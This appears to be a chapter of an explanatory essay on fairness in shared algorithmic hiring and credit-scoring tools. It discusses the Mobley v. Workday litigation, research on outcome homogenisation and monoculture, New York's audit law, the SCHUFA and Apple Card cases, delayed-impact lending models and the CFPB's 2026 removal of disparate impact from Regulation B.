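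The Supreme Court may soon return to the question of totals in a case about school admissions. In the 2010s Montgomery County, Maryland, changed how it admits pupils to selective middle schools. A group of parents argues that the county designed the change to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. K-12 Dive reports that, according to the complaint, their share at one school fell from 45.6 to 31.5 percent during a trial of new criteria. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether that is enough reason to dismiss the case.

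The parents' case concerns intentional discrimination under the Constitution, so *Teal* does not control it, but their argument resembles Brennan's. They object that a government could set racial targets, meet them, and never have to justify how it did so. The county's defence resembles Powell's reasoning because it relies on the group's share of the total. The political sides have largely switched since 1982, when Black employees objected to a defence based on totals. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the ruling could affect disparate impact claims in employment too.

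## Workday: one screening tool used by many employers

Teal's complaint concerned one employer's test. Many employers now screen applicants with software from the same supplier, so someone who does badly with one employer may do badly nearly everywhere. The main US lawsuit about such software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday is a California company whose products employers use to receive and sort job applications.

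### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he has applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools. One was a job at Hewlett Packard that required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Mobley alleges that the tools learned from biased data and that the personality tests some employers require screen out people with depression.

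Workday replied that it only sells software, while the federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she held that it could be liable as an agent of employers if they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet has no role in the hiring decision.

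Lin supported this with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor were not liable as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it, but she let his disparate impact claims go ahead. Mobley did not know who had got the jobs, but she thought the number of rejections made up for this, because Workday was the "common denominator" among them. She compared his rejections to those of a hundred qualified applicants like him who are all turned down by one employer.

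Mobley's 100 rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than the rejection of 100 different applicants would be. If 100 applicants who differ in many ways all fail, a trait they share is a likely explanation. When one man sends all the applications, a weakness in his CV could also explain the rejections. The claimants say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or offers for 7.6 percent of applications, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Someone with that chance each time would fail 100 times in a row only about once in 2,700 cases, but someone with a 2 percent chance would do so 13 percent of the time. Mobley's record is therefore a reason to investigate and not much more. It was enough for the case to proceed in 2024 because a judge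 at that stage assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

### From one claimant to a collective

Four other people over 40 joined Mobley, each of whom had submitted hundreds of applications with almost no success. Lin allowed them to invite others to join the age claim in the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin answered that if discrimination was widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

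Workday also argued that there was no single policy to challenge, because each employer decides whether to turn on the AI features. Lin replied that applicants whose employers left them off do not belong to the collective, and that the effects of one policy usually vary across a large organisation. She identified the injury as having to compete on unequal footing, which is close to Justice Brennan's reasoning in *Teal*. Members can therefore ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified for the jobs, though they may need to show more to receive money.

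In 2026 Lin held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reports. She refused Workday permission to appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 22 June she let claims under California law proceed. The claimants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so she saw no obstacle to applying the state's law to applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability under this law is direct, meaning it depends on what Workday itself did, not on whether a customer is liable. Lin also let proceed a claim that the tools use signs of illness, such as gaps in someone's employment history, to screen out disabled people. This is the career-gap filter from the discussion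 of Rawls, except that a model may have learned it without anyone choosing it.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin has ruled that applicants may bring these claims against a vendor and that the allegations, if true, would support them. Workday told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

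The next decision is about whether the claimants can continue as a group. In September 2026 they asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants on grounds of race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

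- The case concerns three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer configures for itself.
- For most members of the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them.
- The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

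Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting, while Spotlight also considers location, education and years of experience, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

The comparison of employers is Workday's best argument, since it suggests that the claimants would have done just as badly without the AI. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so the comparison might reveal only a very large effect. A better test would track the success rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after those employers turned the features on.

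Workday has tested its tools for bias and cites the testing when it defends itself to the press. The claimants cannot see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The results may well be favourable to Workday, but for now neither side has public evidence that would settle whether the tools are biased.

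The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact claims, as the 2026 legal opinion discussed under *Teal* shows, so private claimants now have to bring most of these claims themselves.

### A harm that no single rejection reveals

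Suppose the same 1,024 people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, each applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance (one half to the tenth power) of being rejected by all ten, so on average this happens to one person. If all ten use one tool with the same settings, it rejects the same 512 people at every employer.

| | Ten independent screens | Five employers share a tool | All ten share a tool |
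|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants each employer rejects | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Average number of screens an applicant passes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Applicants who fail everywhere | 1 | 16 | 512 |

An auditor who reads the rejections one by one may find nothing wrong, because each employer has to reject somebody and each rejection may be defensible. Examining a single employer doesn't reveal the difference either, because it has 512 rejections in every case. The auditor can see the difference only by following the applicants from one employer to the next.

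Sharing a tool also affects group fairness. Suppose every employer passes 40 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. With ten independent screens, 99.4 percent of group A and 99.9 percent of group B get through at least one, so the gap nearly disappears. With one shared tool, each applicant gets the same result from all ten employers, so the figures stay at 40 and 50 percent.

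Workday's customers are probably closer to the independent case than the lawsuit suggests. Of the roughly 600 employers in the claimants' declarations, fewer than one in five had turned on a challenged feature. If two of the ten employers in the example shared a tool, only 2 people would fail everywhere. The declarations may not be typical, though. A specialist would also be much worse off if nearly all of their possible employers used the same feature.

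Even without a shared tool, employers' decisions are never fully independent, because they read the same CVs. If ten employers reject someone who lacks the required licence, their agreement is not a sign of unfairness. A shared tool is a serious concern when it excludes people for no good reason.

### When arbitrary exclusion becomes a wrong

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman examine those cases in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone. Suppose a manager interviews only people whose CVs use a particular font. Her rule is foolish, but the people she ignores can apply elsewhere, and she does not owe them a better one. Machine learning can produce similar rules because it finds patterns in past data that have nothing to do with the work.

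Arbitrary rejection raises a different moral problem when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. One quirk may then exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities, and nobody has a good enough reason for such broad exclusion. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the pattern of exclusion rather than ask every employer to stop being arbitrary.

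Adding some randomness can reduce the number of applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose the shared tool reliably identifies the best 256 of 1,024 applicants and the weakest 256, but cannot distinguish among the 512 in the middle. If each employer holds its own lottery for the middle group and passes half of it, every employer still rejects 512 people, but the number rejected everywhere drops from 512 to about 256, nearly all of them from the weakest group. The lotteries don't lower the quality of the applicants each employer passes unless the tool can in fact rank the middle group.

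Creel and Hellman's argument does not fit the legal claims in *Mobley* very well. Disparate impact claims depend on differences between protected groups. If a tool rejects an applicant everywhere because of an odd phrase in her CV, she has the complaint Creel and Hellman describe, but she has no legal claim unless the phrase is linked to race, sex, age or disability. Members of Mobley's collective, however, may have a claim even if other employers interviewed them, because their injury is having to compete on unequal footing, not exclusion from the whole market.

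### Measurements of shared failure

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this effect *outcome homogenisation* and propose a way to measure it. They divide the share of people whom every system misjudges by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. For example, if three systems each misjudge 10 percent of people and their errors are independent, all three should misjudge 0.1 percent of people. If all three actually misjudge 4 percent, the ratio is 40. In their experiments, models that shared training data reliably misjudged the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups may miss much of it.

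In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues then studied commercial systems that recognise text, images and speech. In 11 datasets, there were regularly some cases that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, most of the cases it newly got right were ones a competitor already got right, so switching suppliers gave little help to those who needed it most. None of these systems screened job applicants, and some inputs, such as a blurred photograph, are hard for any system. A high ratio can therefore reflect difficult cases as well as shared flaws.

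Recruiters now also use large language models to read CVs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. So employers who buy from competing vendors may still reject the same people, and this could become more common as the models improve.

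Other work identifies traits that several models penalise. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu and colleagues found that language models favoured CVs they had written. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If most employers used the same model, people who write their own CVs would be at a disadvantage with most of them. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared how language models rated interview transcripts from British and Indian job seekers. The Indian transcripts received lower scores even when anonymised, partly because of differences in sentence structure and vocabulary. Changing the names made no significant difference.

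### Whether a shared tool is worse overall

A shared hiring algorithm can lower the average quality of the people hired, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where *monoculture* means many decision-makers relying on one algorithm.

In an invented example, two firms each have one job to fill and choose in random order from a pool with one outstanding applicant. A firm's own recruiter recognises her 60 percent of the time, and a commercial tool does so 80 percent of the time. These judgments are all independent of one another. A firm that overlooks her hires an ordinary applicant. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

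| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the tool | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40 percent chance of hiring her, compared with 42 percent when neither had the tool. Her chance of being recognised falls from 84 to 80 percent, because if the tool overlooks her, nobody else assesses her. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the tool and the other its recruiter, which gives her a 92 percent chance, but the firm with the recruiter would gain by switching to the tool.

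The loss here is only four points, and later work suggests that a loss this small is typical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option to adopt a common tool can reduce welfare only modestly if firms choose rationally whether to use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Firms can reduce the loss further by using the ranking strategically. If every firm pursues the same few top applicants, most will fail to hire, but a firm that looks further down may find good applicants the others have ignored. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms use a shared score this way instead of simply following it.

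*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also compares three arrangements in simulations: a single shared tool, separate tools, and a shared ensemble, which combines many independent assessments into one score. The ensemble did best, separate tools did almost as well, and the single tool did worst. The ensemble uses all the firms' information in every decision, while a firm with a separate tool uses only the information it has.

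This is a good argument for pooling information, but it does not answer Creel and Hellman. An ensemble misjudges fewer people, but those it wrongly rejects are still rejected by every employer that uses it. If ten employers each reject half their applicants with the same ensemble, all ten still reject the same 512 people. The welfare studies measure the total quality of matches, and a small total loss can consist of a very large loss for a few people.

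Some applicants gain from a shared tool. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg show in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) that it can give more people their first-choice job, because anyone who passes gets offers from many employers and can choose among them. A shared tool also reduces the advantage of applying to many places. If each employer screens independently and passes half of applicants, someone who applies to two employers has a 75 percent chance of passing at least one screen, and someone who applies to ten has a 99.9 percent chance. With a shared tool that passes half, both have a 50 percent chance. People with less time to spend on applications are therefore at less of a disadvantage.

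A shared tool is also easier to correct. If 500 employers use one model that penalizes career gaps, the vendor can repair it once, whereas if each employer has a recruiter who dislikes career gaps, someone has to persuade or sue all 500. Lin's agent theory makes this legally possible by giving the vendor its own duty. But someone has to find the fault first, and the test data in *Mobley* remain privileged.

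### New York City's audit law

New York City tries to make such faults public through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The audit examines the tool, but the law places the duty on the employers and employment agencies that use it, not on the vendor.

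The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may then be sued under other laws. The categories don't include age or disability, so an audit would provide no evidence about Mobley's age claim.

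For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large disparity created by the employer's decision rule. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, so the shares are equal and their ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 75 of them are men, the interview rates are 15 percent for men and 5 percent for women, a ratio of 0.33.

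The ratio also does not measure how well the tool identifies people who can do the job. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would score close to 1 in a large sample, even though its choices would have no connection to ability. The ratio does not cover later interviews, where a disparity may grow or shrink. It would be identical in every column of the table with ten employers, because it is based on the rejections at each employer and not on how many people all ten reject.

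Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because under the city's rules it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read a Workday rating alongside the CV could decide that it is exempt, and outsiders have no way to check.

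The city has not checked very thoroughly either. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the penalties matter little if nobody detects violations. The city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Connecticut, by contrast, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026). This gives employers there a reason to examine their tools even if nobody inspects them, but each employer still answers only for its own applicants.

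Auditing one employer cannot measure exclusion across employers, because an employer cannot see what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. Workday hosts the applications, but its contracts prohibit it from accessing applicants' confidential data without a court order. A regulator could require vendors to count, without naming anyone, how many people a tool has rejected at every employer they applied to, and to compare that number with the number expected if each employer decided independently. The regulator could then ask the vendor to justify the difference, for instance by showing that the people its tool rejects everywhere lack skills the jobs require.

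## Credit scoring: the score, the loan and what happens afterwards

Lenders shared scoring tools long before employers did. A few companies keep payment records on most adults in a country and use them to calculate scores for lenders, so an error in one company's files can affect a borrower's applications at several banks. The consequences of a lending decision are also unusually easy to observe. The companies record whether a borrower repays or defaults, which changes the borrower's next score, whereas an employer rarely learns what happened to someone it rejected.

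### Who controls each step

The woman in the first example applied for a $10,000 loan, and the bank refused her because her estimated probability of repayment was 80 percent. Several organisations contributed to that refusal.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Creditors report her debts and payments to a credit agency | The creditors and the agency |
| Score | A model turns the records into a probability of repayment | The agency, or the bank if it has its own model |
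| Cut-off | The bank refuses everyone below 85 percent | The bank |
| Price | The bank could lend to her at a higher interest rate | The bank |
| Repayment | A borrower repays or defaults, and the bank reports this to the agency | The borrower, but illness, job loss and the price also matter |

A mistake in the first step affects all the others. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cites a federal study which found that 5 percent of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. Accurate records can also mislead. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, do not usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. Someone who repays ten of these loans therefore gains nothing, while one default counts against her. The department notes that people with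 limited access to ordinary banks tend to belong to communities of colour, so a bank that treats every score alike may still underestimate how likely these applicants are to repay.

Because control is divided this way, the bank can tell a refused applicant that the score came from the agency, and the agency can tell her that the bank made the decision.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

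The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began with a loan refusal in Germany. A lender turned down a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court to interpret the law.

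Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

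The court held that SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision. It thought the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. It concluded that the score affected OQ significantly because the Wiesbaden judges had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that calculates it has to comply with Article 22.

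The court wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded this information from the bank but not from SCHUFA, and a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

Under this ruling, an output's legal status depends on how the companies that buy it make decisions. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low SCHUFA score, while another has a loan officer who also reads bank statements and often approves such people. SCHUFA's score is a decision when it goes to the first bank but may not be when it goes to the second. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the holding rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, which an agency does not control. An agency that sells to thousands of lenders would find it simplest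 to give every borrower the safeguards.

The EU court did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to decide whether a German statute validly authorised the scoring. They already seriously doubted that it did, because the statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

In February 2025 the EU court ruled on trade secrets in a case about another agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that an agency must explain to a person, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If the agency claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

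An explanation like this can help a borrower find a wrong entry, but it cannot show her how the model treats women or minorities in general. One surprising result may also suggest a pattern that isn't there.

### Apple Card: two spouses and 400,000 applicants

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference in his marriage. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the lending decisions, and many people concluded that its algorithm discriminated against women.

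The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, using the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. It used regression analysis, a statistical method that can compare men and women while holding factors such as income and debt constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. It also asked the bank to justify its decision about each person who had complained to the department. The bank was able to justify every decision with lawful factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

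Couples who share their money can have very different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. A few striking pairs are poor evidence about the whole portfolio, just as Borden and Prater were poor evidence about COMPAS scores overall.

The regression does not test whether the characteristics it held constant are fair. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to everyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else, and that 60 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants have such a mortgage. Men get $7,600 on average and women $5,800. A regression that accounts for mortgages finds no difference, because a man and a woman with the same record get the same limit. Whether the $1,800 gap is acceptable depends on how well a mortgage predicts repayment and whether another factor would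 predict it as well. The department published no average limits for men and women, so outsiders cannot tell how large any such gap was for the Apple Card. It did find that the bank had a programme to prevent its model from producing disparate impact.

The department warned against reading too much into the result. It called unequal access to credit a systemic problem and explained how lawful scoring can perpetuate earlier discrimination. For example, Wells Fargo settled a federal case in 2012 after an investigation showed that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers to subprime mortgages while offering cheaper prime loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Borrowers with subprime loans are more likely to default than similar borrowers with prime loans. Steering can therefore lower the scores of people who would have repaid the cheaper loan, and later lenders who rely on those scores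 will see only the defaults.

The department was more critical of how the bank treated its customers. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's limit, and federal law did not require an explanation, because lenders must give reasons for refusing credit but not for offering a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal. Once the complaints became public, the bank reviewed both wives' files, raised their limits to match their husbands' within days and dropped the waiting period. The department concluded that the bank could have reviewed limits faster from the start, and it thought pressure to launch by a fixed date had made the problems worse. The customers had good reason to complain about the missing explanations and slow appeals, although the data did not support their accusation of discrimination.

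### How equal approval can harm the group it favours

The New York investigators examined decisions at the time the bank made them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, instead study what a lending policy does to borrowers' scores afterwards. Let ρ be the probability that a borrower repays. In their simulation, repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. The average change in score is therefore

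Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. The woman with an 80 percent chance of repayment would gain 30 points on average, so a bank with an 85 percent minimum denies her a loan that would probably help her. Banks tend to be stricter than borrowers' interests require because they lose the money they lent when a borrower defaults and earn only the interest when one repays. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's score on average.

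To find the effect on a whole group, they add up the expected changes for everyone the bank approves and divide by the size of the group. People whom the bank refuses count as unchanged. They compare three policies:

- Under the profit-only policy, the bank makes every loan that it expects to be profitable.
- Under equal approval, which is demographic parity, the bank must approve the same share of each group. It chooses the share that earns the most.
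- Under equal opportunity, the bank must approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Again it chooses the most profitable share.

In an invented example, a bank earns $1,000 when a customer repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults, so it profits on average only from people with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 90 percent chance, 200 have a 70 percent chance and 600 have a 30 percent chance. Group B has 6,000 people, of whom 3,600 have a 90 percent chance and 2,400 have a 70 percent chance. On average, a loan raises the borrower's score by 52.5 points at 90 percent and 7.5 points at 70 percent, and lowers it by 82.5 points at 30 percent.

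| | Profit only | Equal approval | Equal opportunity | Best for A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 200 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Approved in group B | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,499 | 3,600 |
| Average change in A's scores | +10.5 | −4.5 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| Bank's profit | $1.90m | $1.30m | $1.75m | $1.80m |

A bank that has to approve both groups at the same rate earns more by approving 60 percent of each than by approving fewer people in group B, because group B is large and its best customers are profitable. To reach 60 percent in group A, it has to lend to 200 people with a 30 percent chance of repayment, and about 140 of them default. Group A's average score falls by 4.5 points, whereas it would have risen by 10.5 if the bank had pursued only profit. If the two groups were the same size, the bank would approve no more than 40 percent of either and group A's average would rise,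 so this policy puts a small minority at greater risk.

Equal opportunity works well in this example because it extends lending no further than the people with a 70 percent chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues prove that in other cases it can lower a group's scores, and can even lead a bank to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Neither fairness requirement is always better than the other. The profit-only policy never lowers a group's average score in their model, but this depends on their assumption about the bank. A lender that collects high fees can make money from customers who are likely to default, so its pursuit of profit can harm them.

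"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also tests the policies on 301,536 real credit scores of Black and white borrowers from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, equal approval lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it. A bank with such high losses lends only to people with more than a 91 percent chance of repaying, so it refuses many who would benefit from a loan. Requiring it to approve more of them is therefore less likely to lower the group's average score.

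All of this assumes that the scores are right. If a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's chance of repayment, a fairness requirement is more likely to help. Suppose the 600 people in group A's lowest band really have a 70 percent chance of repaying, but the bank scored them too low because it never saw the payday loans they repaid. Equal approval would then raise the group's average score by 13.5 points instead of lowering it by 4.5. A bank that pursues only profit may not discover this mistake, because it never lends to these people and so never sees them repay.

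Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could aim directly to raise the disadvantaged group's scores while capping its own lost profit. This policy, shown in the last column of the table, helps group A as much as equal opportunity does, costs the bank less and does not reduce the number of loans to group B. However, it requires an accurate forecast of how loans affect borrowers. Like equal approval, it also uses a lower cut-off for group A than for group B, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that separate cut-offs may face legal challenges.

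The model leaves out some of the harm of a refusal. Someone who cannot get a loan may borrow from a more expensive lender, or may never build the credit history that other lenders want to see. Averages can also hide individual losses. Under equal opportunity, group A gains 12 points on average, but about 80 of its 400 borrowers still default and lose 150 points each.

Later researchers have extended the model to cover longer periods. In 2020, Xueru Zhang and colleagues studied repeated decisions and found that the same fairness requirement can narrow or widen the gap between groups in the long run, depending on how decisions change people's qualifications. Such gaps matter for what Rawls calls background justice. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to train a model so that the probability of an unacceptable delayed effect stays below a limit the user sets.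 The user still has to decide which effects are acceptable and needs data on what happened after earlier decisions.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

A bank can often approve more people from a disadvantaged group without setting a separate cut-off for each group, by choosing a different model, because models that predict repayment about equally well may approve different people. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the bank compares its current model with a version that ignores how long applicants have lived at their address.

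| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 400 | 500 |
| Approved in group B | 600 | 580 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Defaults | 50 of 1,000 loans | 55 of 1,080 loans |

The alternative leads to 80 more loans and only five more defaults. The new loans are therefore nearly as safe as the old ones, and the change is unlikely to cause the harm that Liu and colleagues describe. Every applicant also faces the same model and the same cut-off.

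Until 2026, federal credit rules gave lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. Under those rules, as in employment law, a lender could lose a disparate impact case if another practice would serve its business need with less disparity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, reported that its examiners had assessed whether credit card companies looked for such alternatives.

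It makes sense to place this duty on the lender, because a refused applicant lacks the data to train a rival model, while the lender can test hundreds of versions before it uses one. The duty is also limited, since someone has to decide how many extra defaults are reasonable, and a search may fail. In the months after the Apple Card's launch, Goldman Sachs tried using Apple purchase histories to reconsider some applicants with little or no credit record whom it would otherwise have refused. It ended the experiment because the data did not make its predictions more accurate.

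### The end of the effects test in federal credit rules

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes most of the legal pressure to search. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Since 1977 its implementing rule, Regulation B, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, like the one in employment law. The revised regulation, in force since 21 July, states that the Act does not authorise disparate impact liability. The change follows Executive Order 14281. The CFPB had already acted on the executive order by closing examinations and terminating orders that relied on disparate impact, according to Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*.

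The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait. The agency concludes that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). It adds that the Act lacks the language providing for disparate impact that some other anti-discrimination laws contain (WBK, *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*).

The National Consumer Law Center answers that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years, as had the CFPB under three earlier administrations. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell (2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites an online lender that claimed to draw on more than ten thousand potential variables about its customers, and wants the CFPB to explain how anyone could detect intentional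 discrimination in models of that size.

The CFPB has a better textual argument here than the Justice Department has in employment law, where Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The critics have to rely more on legislative history and long practice. Their practical objection, that a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, is a strong reason for Congress to keep or restore the test. But the difficulty of proving intent is not evidence of what the words of the 1974 Act mean.

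The rule also significantly limits special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders, particularly those based on race, colour, national origin or sex (Mayer Brown, 2026). Lenders use these programmes to reach groups that have had trouble getting credit. A bank that wanted to adopt the policy in the last column of the table for a racial minority would therefore face a further obstacle, but it may still search voluntarily for a model with a smaller gap.

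Other laws still apply. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not ordinary credit cards or car loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. States also have their own laws. New York prohibits credit discrimination by race, sex, disability and other traits, and its regulator tested the Apple Card for disparate impact while enforcing both state and federal law. A borrower's protection against a skewed model now depends more on the type of loan and where she lives.

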